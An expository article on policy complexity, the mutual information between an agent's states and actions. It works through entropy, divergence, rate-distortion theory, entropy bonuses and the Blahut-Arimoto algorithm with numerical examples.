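# Policy complexity as mutual information between states and actions

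## What a policy is and how information is measured in bits

Policy information measures how strongly the actions of an agent, such as a person, an animal or a computer program, depend on the situation it is in. It is zero if the agent behaves the same way in every situation, and high if the agent reliably does something different in each one. Formally, it is the mutual information between the states an agent meets and the actions it takes, written I(S;A) and measured in bits per decision. Cognitive scientists call it policy complexity and use it to study how people trade reward against mental effort. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from reward, researchers use it as a penalty during training.

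*Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making* (Liu, Gershman and Bari, 2025) illustrates the trade-off with a doctor. Tailoring every prescription to the patient's profile gives the best results, but the doctor has to take in more about each patient and remember a more complicated scheme of treatments. Prescribing whatever works tolerably well for most people takes less effort but gives somewhat less benefit. Tailored prescribing has higher policy information, and the definitions below let us measure the difference in bits.

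### States, actions and rewards

One experiment by Liu and colleagues is simple enough to serve as an example throughout. A participant sees one of four images and presses one of four keys. Each image has one best key, which earns a reward with probability 0.75, while any other key earns it with probability 0.25. Each image appears twice in each run of eight trials, in random order, so all four are equally frequent.

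The image is the state and the key press is the action. More generally, a state is the agent's situation when it chooses, described fully enough to predict what reward each action will bring. A policy is the rule π(a|s) that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A participant who always presses the best key earns 0.75 rewards per trial on average. One who presses the same key every time is right for one image in four and earns 0.375. A participant who has learned the task imperfectly, and presses the best key 70 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time, earns 0.60.

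The standard mathematical model of such tasks is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for rewards, and transition probabilities, which give the chance that action a in state s leads to some next state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the image task, a key press has no influence on which image follows. Tasks of this kind are called contextual bandits, and much of the theory starts with them for simplicity, as *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* does. In a maze, by contrast, a left turn determines which junction comes next, so a good policy has to account for rewards several steps away.

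Tishby and Polani (2011), in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, point out that this framework defines the best policy as the one that collects the most reward, without accounting for the processing needed to carry it out. A simple organism or a very small robot may be incapable of that much processing, and may do better with a policy that is nearly as good but requires less. Measuring the processing a policy requires takes a few ideas from information theory.

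### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone has seen it. For a random variable X with probabilities p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The next image in the task has four equally likely possibilities, so its entropy is 2 bits, and identifying it takes two yes-or-no questions. An outcome that is certain has zero entropy. For n possible outcomes, entropy is highest when they are equally likely, at log₂ n bits. Some papers use natural logarithms instead, which give entropy in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

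Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains in one variable once the other is known, averaged over the values of the other. For an agent, the relevant case is the conditional action entropy H(A|S), the randomness left in the action when one knows the state. The participant who is right 70 percent of the time chooses among the keys with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 whichever image appears, so

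H(A|S) = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 1.36 bits.

For a participant who always presses the best key it is zero.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)].

Let p be the imperfect participant's key probabilities for one image, and let q give each key probability 0.25. Then the divergence is D(p‖q) = 0.7 log₂ 2.8 + 0.3 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.64 bits. This is the average number of extra bits used when outcomes that follow p are encoded with a code designed for q. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is infinite if q gives zero probability to an outcome that can happen under p. Swapping p and q can change the value, and in this example it gives 0.62 bits.

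Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. For states and actions,

I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S).

Here H(A) is the entropy of the marginal action distribution P(a), which records how often the agent takes each action when one averages over all states. Each key is the best one for exactly one image, so the imperfect participant presses all four equally often overall, and H(A) is 2 bits. The policy information is therefore 2 − 1.36 ≈ 0.64 bits per decision. The same number appeared in the divergence example for a reason. Mutual information is also the average divergence between what the agent does in a particular state and what it does overall:

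I(S;A) = Σ P(s) Σ π(a|s) log₂ [π(a|s)/P(a)],

where the first sum runs over states and the second over actions. P(s) is the state distribution, the frequency with which each state counts in the average.

Mutual information is zero only when action and state are independent. It is also symmetric, so an observer who saw the key press but not the image would gain 0.64 bits about which image had been on the screen. Mutual information can't exceed H(S) or H(A), so the maximum in this task is 2 bits, which the participant who always presses the best key reaches. Someone who reliably pressed a different bad key for each image would also reach 2 bits, with an average reward of 0.25, because policy information measures how much actions depend on states, regardless of reward.

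### The policy as a noisy channel

Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. The theory's central problem is how to reproduce at one point, exactly or approximately, a message selected at another. In this theory, a channel is anything that turns an input into an output with certain probabilities. A policy is therefore a channel whose input is a state and whose output is an action. The channel is noisy when the same state can lead to different actions.

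Liu and colleagues divide the channel into two stages. An encoder turns the state into an internal codeword, and a second step turns the codeword into an action. The codeword's required length depends on which differences between states the policy uses. *Dopaminergic Balance between Reward Maximization and Policy Complexity* (Parush, Tishby and Bergman, 2011) gives an example with four equally likely states and two actions. Suppose the agent takes the first action in states 1 and 2 and the second action in states 3 and 4. It needs to know only which pair the current state belongs to, so a codeword of one binary digit is enough, and I(S;A) is 1 bit. If the agent always takes the first action, or tosses a coin in every state, it needs no codeword, and I(S;A) is 0.

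No single message is 0.64 of a digit long, so coding theory interprets the imperfect participant's 0.64 bits as an average over a long sequence of decisions encoded together. A decision encoded on its own may need more. Tishby and Polani acknowledge this difficulty, because an agent's run through a task can be short. They suggest imagining either that the task restarts forever or that many decision processes share one pool of processing power. They expect either interpretation to supply the long sequences that the theorems require, but they leave the question to later work. I(S;A) is most safely read as a lower bound on the average information about the state that must reach the point where the agent selects its action. A brain or a program may well use far more. The bound is also per decision, unlike algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the whole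 state-to-action mapping.

The word "capacity" also means slightly different things in the two fields. In communications engineering, the channel is fixed, and its capacity is the highest mutual information that any choice of inputs can achieve. In the study of decisions, the environment supplies the inputs, and the agent can change the channel, which is its policy. A capacity limit is then an upper bound on the mutual information between states and actions that the agent's policy can have.

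### Where the measure came from

The mathematics comes from rate-distortion theory, Shannon's account of how far one can compress a message when the copy need not be perfect. The rate-distortion function is the smallest mutual information I(X;Z) between a source X and its copy Z that keeps the average distortion, or damage done by replacing X with Z, below a chosen level. Treating states as the source, actions as the copy and lost reward as the distortion gives a theory of acting on limited information. In this theory, the reward-complexity frontier is the highest attainable reward at each level of policy information.

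Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022) explain in a short survey, *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, that the translation is not perfect. In a task with many steps, the value of an action depends on what the agent will do afterwards, so the measure of damage changes whenever the policy changes, and the frequencies of the states can change too. Neither problem arises in the image task, because the experimenters set both the reward probabilities and the frequencies of the images.

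Economists came to the idea by observing that people respond slowly to news. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) assumed that a decision-maker's actions can depend on observations only through a channel of finite capacity. He showed that this constraint can play much the same role in a model as the more familiar assumptions of noisy observations or a penalty for changing behavior. The approach is called rational inattention because ignoring some of the available information can be the best choice for someone who cannot process all of it.

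Tishby and Polani extended the Markov decision process to account for the information that acting requires. They started from an analogy between actions and codes. If each junction in a maze is replaced by a roundabout, where the only choice is to take the next exit or keep going, any route becomes a string of binary decisions. The length of the shortest string connecting two places then measures the complexity of getting from one to the other. For uncertain worlds, they instead used an expected number of bits, summed over the agent's whole future, and included the information that the environment contributes when it determines the next state. I(S;A) is narrower because it covers a single decision and leaves out the environment's contribution.

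Parush and colleagues defined policy complexity as the mutual information between states and actions in a model of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. They proposed that these structures balance reward against policy complexity, and that the chemical messenger dopamine sets the balance, with more dopamine making choices less dependent on the state. They supported the proposal with a simulated two-choice task, which is weak evidence about real brains, but the definition does not depend on that evidence.

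From 2020, Samuel Gershman, Lucy Lai and their collaborators at Harvard developed the idea into a general account of human and animal choice called policy compression. *Policy compression* (Lai, 2024) describes it as simplifying action policies so that representing them takes fewer resources. *Resource-rational decision making* (Bhui, Lai and Gershman, 2021) argues that two apparent defects of human choice, randomness and the habit of repeating frequent actions, are both what one should expect from an agent that makes the best use of a channel with limited capacity. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* (Gershman and Lak, 2024) applied the measure to animals and found that their performance on a perceptual task was near the best possible for their level of policy complexity.

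Arumugam and colleagues connect the cognitive literature to parallel work in reinforcement learning. Some reinforcement learning methods limit I(S;A) directly. Others penalize the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's policy and a reference policy. When the reference is the agent's own marginal action distribution, the average penalty equals I(S;A).

People who study trained AI systems have their own reason to want such a number. Many different objectives can produce behavior that earns the same reward in training, and one common conjecture is that training favors the simpler objectives. Nobody can yet reliably read a system's objective from its internal parameters, but anyone with access to the system can record its behavior. A measure of simplicity that needs only behavior would therefore be valuable if it tracked the simplicity of the objective. Whether policy information does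 so is an open question.

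## Computing the complexity of a known policy, and why action entropy does not give it

When the policy is known exactly, computing policy information takes only arithmetic. The policy can be written as a table with one row per state and one column per action. Each row holds the probabilities π(a|s) and sums to 1. Suppose that in the image task the best key is key 1 for image 1, key 2 for image 2, and so on, and that a participant cannot tell images 1 and 2 apart. She presses key 1 for both and the best key for every other image.

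| State | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 | Divergence from P(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Image 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Image 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 bits |
| Image 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 bits |
| P(a) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | average: 1.5 bits |

The calculation has four steps. First, give each state its weight P(s), which here is 0.25 because the images are equally frequent. (Other weights would generally give another answer.) Second, average the rows using those weights:

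P(a) = Σ P(s) π(a|s), summed over states.

This gives the bottom row of the table. Third, take the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each row from P(a). In the row for image 1, only key 1 has nonzero probability, so the divergence is 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. For image 3 it is log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits. Entries of zero contribute nothing, and the divergences here are always finite because any action with nonzero probability in a row also has nonzero probability in the average. Fourth, average the divergences using the same weights, which gives the participant's policy information as 1.5 bits per decision.

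Gershman and Lai (2021) used this formula in *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia* to compare patients with healthy people. They report their results in nats, so the participant above would appear at 1.04 on their graphs.

The shorter formula H(A) − H(A|S) gives the same number. To see why, split the logarithm of the ratio π(a|s)/P(a) into log₂ π(a|s) minus log₂ P(a), and average each part separately. The first part averages to

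Σ P(s) Σ π(a|s) log₂ π(a|s) = −H(A|S).

In the second part, log₂ P(a) does not depend on the state, so we can sum over states first. The sum Σ P(s) π(a|s) is P(a) by definition, which leaves Σ P(a) log₂ P(a) = −H(A). Subtracting the second part from the first gives −H(A|S) + H(A). For the participant who confuses two images, H(A) is 1.5 bits, and H(A|S) is zero because she always gives the same response to a given image.

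### Five policies compared

The next table applies the calculation to five policies, all with four equally frequent states and four actions. All values are in bits.

| Policy | Marginal action entropy, H(A) | Conditional action entropy | Policy information, I(S;A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random: every key has probability 0.25 in every state | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Constant: the same key in every state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
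| One action per state: a different key for each image | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Two states share an action | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Right key 70 percent of the time, each other key 10 percent | 2 | 1.357 | 0.643 |

The random and constant policies are as far apart in entropy as two policies over four actions can be, yet both have zero policy information, because seeing the image doesn't help predict the next key press. Under the random policy, all four keys are equally likely whatever the image shows, while the constant policy always presses the same key.

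Neither entropy alone determines policy information. Three policies in the table have a conditional action entropy of zero, and their policy information is 0, 1.5 and 2 bits. Three have a marginal action entropy of 2 bits, and their policy information is 0, 0.643 and 2 bits.

A policy can be deterministic and still have zero complexity, as the constant policy does, because it takes the same action in every state. Some correct examples in the literature can easily suggest otherwise. Gershman and Lak compare a 3-bit policy that has a low-entropy distribution over actions with a 1-bit policy that has a high-entropy distribution. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* gives deterministic mappings as an example of high complexity and random actions as an example of low complexity.

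Robotics researchers ran into the same problem when they wanted policy information to be high. In *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to select good demonstrations for a robot to imitate. Predictable demonstrations, with a low H(A|S), are easier to imitate. But a demonstrator who did the same thing in every situation would have the lowest possible H(A|S), and a robot that copied them would not need to observe its surroundings. Scoring demonstrations by H(A) − H(A|S), which equals I(S;A), solves this because a constant demonstrator scores zero. Filtering the data by an estimate of I(S;A) improved the resulting policies by 5 to 10 percent on a standard set of simulated tasks.

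Physicists who study complex systems have long distinguished randomness from complexity. In *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation*, Feldman, McTague and Crutchfield (2008) describe a common requirement that a measure of structural complexity, meaning the amount of organization in a system, should be zero both for a perfectly predictable system and for a perfectly random one, such as a series of fair coin tosses. Policy information meets this requirement only partly. It is zero for the constant and random policies, but it can be high for other policies that are fully predictable. Feldman and colleagues also surveyed a wide range of physical and mathematical systems, found no universal relationship between randomness and complexity, and warn against assuming one.

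If the policy is deterministic, H(A|S) is zero and I(S;A) equals H(A), as in the constant, one-action-per-state and shared-action rows of the table. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) uses this to reduce the calculation to H(A), sorting each continuous action into narrow bins and computing the entropy of the bin frequencies. If the policy is partly random, H(A) is higher than I(S;A). For the participant who is right 70 percent of the time, H(A) is 2 bits, about three times the correct value.

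### What an entropy bonus penalizes

The difference between entropy and information matters in practice because many reinforcement-learning programs train with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for choosing actions randomly, proportional to the conditional action entropy. The bonus is usually meant to make the agent explore and behave more robustly. It also discourages sharply defined responses to each state, but this only partly limits policy information.

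With |A| actions, the highest possible conditional entropy is log₂|A|, so giving a bonus for H(A|S) amounts to charging a penalty for the shortfall log₂|A| − H(A|S). The constant log₂|A| has no effect on which policy is best. Substituting H(A) − I(S;A) for H(A|S) turns the penalty into I(S;A) + log₂|A| − H(A). The last two terms are the divergence of the marginal action distribution from the uniform distribution, which gives every action the probability 1/|A|:

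log₂|A| − H(A|S) = I(S;A) + D(P(a)‖uniform).

The entropy penalty is thus the sum of two terms, the first measuring how much actions depend on the state and the second how unevenly actions are used overall. For the constant policy, the first term is zero and the second is 2 bits. For the participant who confuses two images, the terms are 1.5 and 0.5 bits. In the other three rows of the table, all keys are equally frequent overall, so the second term is zero and the entropy penalty equals the policy information.

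In the image task, the random and constant policies both earn 0.375 rewards per trial. A penalty on policy information is zero for both, but an entropy bonus favors the random policy by 2 bits per decision, times the bonus's weight. *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx, 2019) gives an example where this preference is harmful. The agent must reach a goal at the right-hand end of a corridor, so "go right" is the correct action nearly everywhere. If there are four possible moves, always going right incurs the full entropy penalty of 2 bits at every step, even though it requires no information about the agent's position in the corridor.

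Useless actions make the discrepancy larger. Suppose the image task had sixteen keys, twelve of which never earned anything. A participant who pressed the best key for each image would still have a policy information of 2 bits, but her entropy penalty would rise from 2 bits to 4 because she would leave the twelve useless keys unpressed. Unlike policy information, the entropy penalty depends on how many actions the designer included, even actions the agent never takes.

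The decomposition is one case of a more general identity, which *Functional inequalities from the fundamental limits of Bayesian estimation* (2026) calls the golden formula. For any fixed reference distribution q(a) over actions,

average of D(π(·|s)‖q) = I(S;A) + D(P(a)‖q),

where the average runs over states with weights P(s), and π(·|s) is the whole row of the policy table for state s. Choosing the uniform distribution for q gives the entropy penalty. Choosing P(a) makes the last term zero and gives the policy information itself. Since a divergence is never negative, every other reference gives a larger result. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, use this fact to explain how the two kinds of training penalty are related: a program that keeps the reference fixed and uniform gets an entropy penalty,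 and one that also looks for the cheapest reference ends up penalizing I(S;A).

The same identity is useful for checking calculations. In machine learning, the policy is often known but P(a) is impractical to compute. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) describes replacing P(a) with a convenient distribution q, which gives an upper bound that exceeds the true value by exactly D(P(a)‖q). For example, the policy complexity of the participant who confuses two images is 1.5 bits, but assuming that she pressed all four keys equally often would give 2 bits.

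### The largest possible values

The entropies H(S) and H(A), which policy information cannot exceed, are themselves limited by the number of states and the number of actions:

I(S;A) ≤ H(S) ≤ log₂|S| and I(S;A) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂|A|,

where |S| is the number of states. Whichever limit is lower applies. An agent that meets a thousand situations but has only two actions can never exceed 1 bit per decision, however subtle the rule by which it chooses between them.

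*Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* applies the limit for actions to people who consider only some of their options. One example has six equally frequent states, each with its own best action. The maximum policy complexity is log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits for someone who considers all six actions, 1.58 bits for someone who considers three, and 1 bit for someone who considers two.

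Policy complexity reaches its upper limit, H(S), when no two states share an action, because an observer can then always work out the state from the action. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, say that complexity is highest when each state maps to a unique action. That is the natural way to meet the condition, but a policy with some randomness can also meet it. Suppose a participant sees four equally likely images, each with its own two keys, and tosses a coin to decide which of the two to press. Her marginal action entropy is 3 bits and her conditional action entropy is 1 bit, so her policy information is 2 bits. It would also be 2 bits if she always pressed the same one of the two keys for a given image, since either key identifies the image.

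The best policy for a task may have a complexity well below both limits. Lai and Gershman describe a task with three states and three actions in which two of the states have the same rewarded action. If the states are equally frequent, a policy that always chooses the rewarded action takes one action 2/3 of the time and another 1/3 of the time. It earns the maximum reward with a complexity of 0.92 bits, compared with a limit of 1.58 bits.

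### The cost of a single choice

Policy information is an average, and it is often useful to look at the quantity being averaged. Lai and Gershman call it the policy cost:

policy cost = log₂ [π(a|s)/P(a)].

The log ratio compares how likely the agent was to take this action in this state with how often it takes the action in general. For the participant who is right 70 percent of the time, the log ratio for pressing the right key is log₂(0.7/0.25) ≈ 1.49 bits. For a wrong key it is log₂(0.1/0.25) ≈ −1.32 bits, which is negative because she is less likely to press that key when she sees this image than she is overall. The average over her choices for one image is 0.64 bits, as before, and the average for a state can never be negative.

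Because policy cost is defined for each choice, researchers can compare it with measures that vary from trial to trial, such as response time. Lai and Gershman assumed that people respond more slowly when the policy cost is higher, but their model of response times also needed a term for the entropy of the policy in the current state. In some conditions, people keep getting faster as they learn even though policy complexity rises, which falling entropy can explain but complexity alone cannot. Action entropy is therefore worth measuring separately, as an indication of how undecided the agent is.

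Gershman and Lak studied how policy cost relates to dopamine activity in five mice that reported which side of a screen a pattern appeared on. Dopamine responses to the outcome of a choice were smaller when the choice had a higher policy cost, after allowing for the amount of water the mouse received and the average value of the action. Choices with a higher policy cost also tended to bring more water, so the effects of policy cost and water are hard to separate, but leaving policy cost out of the statistical model made its fit clearly worse.

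Averaging policy information over actions but not over states shows how much information an agent uses in each state. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, mapped this quantity for simulated agents crossing a frozen lake with holes in the ice and walking along a cliff. When they penalized policy information during training, it fell to nearly zero over much of each map but stayed high near the holes, near the goal on the lake and along the narrow safe path above the cliff, where a wrong step has serious consequences. They interpret the map as a prediction of where a person would hesitate, though they chose the constants that convert bits into time arbitrarily.

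The average policy cost can be low even when the cost in one state is high. Suppose an agent meets a hundred equally frequent states, takes the same action in ninety-nine of them and takes a different action in the last. The policy cost is 0.014 bits in each of the ordinary states and 6.64 bits in the exceptional one, so the policy information, which is the average, is only 0.08 bits per decision. Grau-Moya and colleagues built a similar example, a small grid world in which the agent must go left exactly once to reach its goal. The policy information of an agent that has learned this is only slightly higher than that of an agent that never goes left and so never reaches the goal.

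## Finding the best reward available at each level of complexity

Policies with the same policy information can earn very different rewards. The reward-complexity frontier is the best reward available at each level of policy information. Finding it is an optimization problem, which has a simple solution when actions don't affect which state comes next.

### The optimization problem and its solution

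Let Q(s,a) be the average reward for taking action a in state s. A policy then earns an average reward of

V = Σ P(s) Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a).

The problem is to find the policy that maximizes V subject to I(S;A) ≤ C, where C is the capacity limit. Lai and Gershman point out that one can also fix a desired level of reward and find the policy that reaches it with the least information. Both problems have the same solution if the desired level is the highest that C allows.

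The usual approach is to replace the limit with a price. Instead of capping information, we maximize

βV − I(S;A)

and adjust the trade-off parameter β until the policy uses the permitted amount. In this expression, and wherever β appears below, information is in nats, which keeps the formulas simple. Leibfried and Grau-Moya instead subtract 1/β times the information from the reward, which is the same problem divided by β.

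I(S;A) depends on the marginal action distribution P(a), which depends on what the agent does in every state, so it is hard to work out the best policy one state at a time. To get around this, we can replace I(S;A) with the policy's average divergence from a reference distribution q(a), and maximize over the policy and q together. The two problems have the same solution because, by the golden formula, the average divergence is lowest when q is P(a), where it equals I(S;A).

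For a fixed q, each state is a separate problem. In state s, the quantity to maximize is

Σ π(a|s) [βQ(s,a) − ln(π(a|s)/q(a))].

Define a candidate policy π\*(a|s) = q(a)·exp(βQ(s,a))/Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ q(a)·exp(βQ(s,a)) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting it in turns the quantity above into

ln Z(s) − D(π(·|s)‖π\*(·|s)).

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π = π\*. So the candidate is the best policy for that q. Conversely, the best q for a given policy is its marginal distribution P(a). Both conditions hold at the solution, which gives

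π(a|s) = P(a)·exp(βQ(s,a))/Z(s).

The agent takes each action with its usual frequency P(a), multiplied by a factor that is larger when the action earns more in the current state. When β is zero, the factor is 1 for every action, so the agent behaves the same way in every state. As β grows, the policy concentrates on the best action in each state. Many reinforcement-learning programs use softmax, a similar rule without P(a), in which π(a|s) is proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)). *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* notes that the two rules are the same when the optimal P(a) is uniform. Otherwise, the optimal policy favors actions that are useful in many states.

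In a task with many steps, a Bellman equation adds future reward to Q(s,a), but Leibfried and Grau-Moya explain that the problem is considerably harder because the policy affects the state distribution.

### The shape of the frontier

The same problem appears in rate-distortion theory under different names.

| Rate-distortion theory | Theory of decisions |
|---|---|
| Source symbol | State s |
| Symbol in the copy | Action a |
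| Test channel | Policy π(a\|s) |
| Reproduction distribution | Marginal action distribution P(a) |
| Distortion | Lost reward: the best Q in state s, minus Q(s,a) |
| Rate | Policy information I(S;A) |
| Multiplier on distortion | Trade-off parameter β |

Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, derives the best test channel for compressing a series of coin tosses and obtains the same exponential form, with a penalty for distortion in place of a bonus for reward. Using lost reward instead of reward doesn't change the policy, because the two differ, apart from sign, by an amount that depends only on the state, and this amount cancels when we divide by Z(s).

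The frontier is concave, meaning that each additional bit brings no more reward than the one before. To see why, suppose an agent tosses a coin before each decision and follows one frontier policy on heads and another on tails. Its average reward is midway between the rewards of the two policies. Someone who saw both the coin and the action would learn an amount about the state midway between the two policies' information, and someone who saw only the action couldn't learn more. The agent therefore earns the midway reward with at most the midway information, so the frontier can't lie below the straight line joining the two policies.

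At the best policy for a given β, a small increase in information adds just enough reward to offset the penalty on that information, so the slope of the frontier is 1/β in reward per nat, as Gershman and Lai also derive. Per bit, it is ln 2/β, or about 0.69/β. The slope falls as information increases, so policies on the frontier that use more information have a higher β.

### A symmetric task

Suppose that in the image task we score one point for the best key and nothing for any other, so that average reward equals accuracy. No key is more useful than another overall, so the best policy presses all four equally often. With P(a) equal to 0.25 throughout, the solution gives the best key a probability of

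e^β/(e^β + 3).

If β is ln 7, the correct key has a probability of 7/10 and each of the other keys has a probability of 1/10. This is the policy of the imperfect participant whose policy information is 0.643 bits. She is therefore on the frontier, and nobody can reach 70 percent accuracy with less information. If all her mistakes for each image had fallen on one particular wrong key, with all keys still equally frequent overall, she would have had the same accuracy but used 1.12 bits, because her mistakes would have depended on the image without increasing her reward.

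| Accuracy | β | Policy information in bits | Slope: extra accuracy per extra bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 | unlimited |
| 50% | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| 70% | ln 7 ≈ 1.95 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 90% | ln 27 ≈ 3.30 | 1.37 | 0.21 |
| 100% | unlimited | 2 | 0 |

Each additional point of accuracy takes more information as accuracy approaches 100 percent. Going from guessing to 70 percent accuracy takes 0.64 bits, and going from 90 to 100 percent takes almost as much.

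The value of β depends on the units of reward. In the original task, the best key earns 0.75 rewards on average and the others 0.25, a difference of 0.5 instead of 1. The 70 percent policy then has a β of 2 ln 7, or 3.89, although its policy information is still 0.643 bits. β values from two experiments are therefore comparable only if their rewards are on the same scale.

### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

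When the actions are not equally useful, P(a) is unknown at the start. The solution for π contains P(a), and P(a) is the average of π over states, so each is needed to compute the other. The standard way to resolve this is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. For policies, it works as follows:

1. Choose a value of β and a starting distribution P(a) in which every action has some probability, such as the uniform distribution.
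2. In each state, set π(a|s) = P(a)·exp(βQ(s,a))/Z(s), using the current P(a).
3. Replace P(a) with the average of the new policy over states, Σ P(s) π(a|s).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until P(a) settles, then compute V and I(S;A), which give one point on the frontier.
5. Repeat with other values of β to trace the rest.

Step 2 finds the best policy for the current reference distribution, and step 3 finds the best reference distribution for the current policy, so neither step can make the objective worse. Every action must start with a nonzero probability because step 2 only multiplies probabilities, so an action that starts at zero stays at zero.

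In one-step problems, the algorithm always approaches the true optimum. Kostina and Tuncel (2017), in *Successive Refinement of Abstract Sources*, prove that after k rounds the objective is within D(P\*‖P₀)/k nats of its best value, where P₀ is the starting distribution and P\* is the optimal one. If P₀ is uniform, this divergence is at most ln|A|, so with four actions, 100 rounds are enough to come within 0.014 nats. For policies, Leibfried and Grau-Moya prove a bound that shrinks at the same rate.

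These are worst cases. In Krishnamachari's tests on coin tosses, 50 rounds brought the relative error below 10⁻¹⁰. Kostina and Tuncel also give a stopping rule. If no action's probability has grown by more than a factor of e^δ in the latest round, the objective is within δ nats of the optimum. Krishnamachari's version stops when the policy information barely changes, which is simpler but gives no such guarantee, since the algorithm may be progressing slowly.

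Finding the policy for a particular capacity limit takes more work because the matching β is unknown. *A Constrained BA Algorithm for Rate-Distortion and Distortion-Rate Functions* (2023) reports that the ordinary algorithm typically needs about 70 trial values to accurately find the multiplier for a given distortion. The paper proposes a variant that works directly from the desired distortion or rate, and whose error also shrinks at least as fast as 1/k. The ordinary algorithm is adequate for drawing the whole frontier, since any reasonable spread of β values will do.

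### An asymmetric task

Suppose a task has three equally frequent states and two actions. Action 1 is right in states 1 and 2, action 2 is right in state 3, and a right action earns one point. An agent that always takes action 1 is right 66.7 percent of the time without using any information about the state.

Suppose we run the algorithm with β = 1, starting with both actions equally likely. In the first round, the agent takes the right action with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.731, in every state. Since action 1 is right in two of the three states, its overall probability rises from 0.5 to 0.577. The second round raises it to 0.636, and it eventually settles at 0.861. Toward the end, each round removes only about 12 percent of the remaining error.

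| β | Right in states 1 and 2 | Right in state 3 | Overall accuracy | Policy information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln 2 ≈ 0.69 or less | 100% | 0% | 66.7% | 0 |
| 1 | 94.4% | 30.6% | 73.1% | 0.078 |
| ln 5 ≈ 1.61 | 93.8% | 62.5% | 83.3% | 0.268 |
| ln 19 ≈ 2.94 | 97.6% | 89.7% | 95.0% | 0.632 |
| unlimited | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.918 |

This task is mathematically the same as compressing tosses of a coin that lands heads one time in three. Krishnamachari derives an exact formula for this problem. The policy information needed for an error rate D is H(1/3) − H(D), where H(p) is the entropy of a coin with probability p of heads. At β = 1, the error rate is 0.269, and the formula gives 0.918 − 0.840 = 0.078 bits.

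For any β up to ln 2, the best policy ignores the state altogether. Kostina and Tuncel's conditions for an optimum explain why. An action can go unused only if the average of exp(βQ(s,a))/Z(s) over states is at most 1. If the agent always takes action 1, then Z(s) is e^β in states 1 and 2 and 1 in state 3, so for action 2 the average is

(2/3)e^(−β) + (1/3)e^β.

This is exactly 1 when β is 0 or ln 2, and lower in between. The first bit on this frontier adds at most one point of reward, so an agent penalized more than one point per bit should not use any information. The symmetric task has no such threshold. Its frontier starts out vertical, and the best policy depends on the state whenever β is above zero.

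The table also shows that the best policy makes mistakes in states 1 and 2 that an agent ignoring the state would never make. Spreading the mistakes over all three states makes the actions less informative about the state, so the policy for β = ln 5 reaches an accuracy of 83.3 percent with only 0.268 bits. An agent that always takes action 1 in states 1 and 2 and chooses at random between the actions in state 3 has the same accuracy but uses 0.317 bits.

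A softmax agent also does worse than the frontier. At β = 1, it takes the right action 73.1 percent of the time in every state, so it matches the optimal policy's overall accuracy but uses 0.143 bits, nearly twice as many. When β is below ln 2, it earns less than an agent that always takes action 1, and its accuracy falls to 50 percent as β approaches zero. Lai and Gershman's three-state task is the same except for a third action that never earns anything. The optimal policy never takes this action, so the frontier is unchanged, but a softmax agent takes it as often as the other wrong action.

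### What a bit guarantees

Gershman and Lai interpret policy information as the average number of bits needed to encode a policy with arbitrarily small error. In the coding theorem behind this interpretation, an encoder takes n states at once, drawn independently from P(s), and sends one of M possible messages. A decoder turns the message into n actions. The rate is (log₂ M)/n bits per decision. As n grows, the lowest rate that allows a given average reward approaches the frontier's value for that reward, and no code of any length can achieve the reward at a lower rate.

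Encoding decisions in short blocks takes more binary digits per decision than the frontier value. One of Krishnamachari's examples corresponds to a task with two actions in which action 2 is right 30 percent of the time. The encoder handles three decisions together and chooses among four sequences of actions: action 1 every time, or action 2 in exactly one of the three positions. Identifying the sequence takes 2 binary digits, or 0.667 per decision, and the resulting actions are wrong 8.1 percent of the time. The frontier value for that error rate is 0.475 bits per decision.

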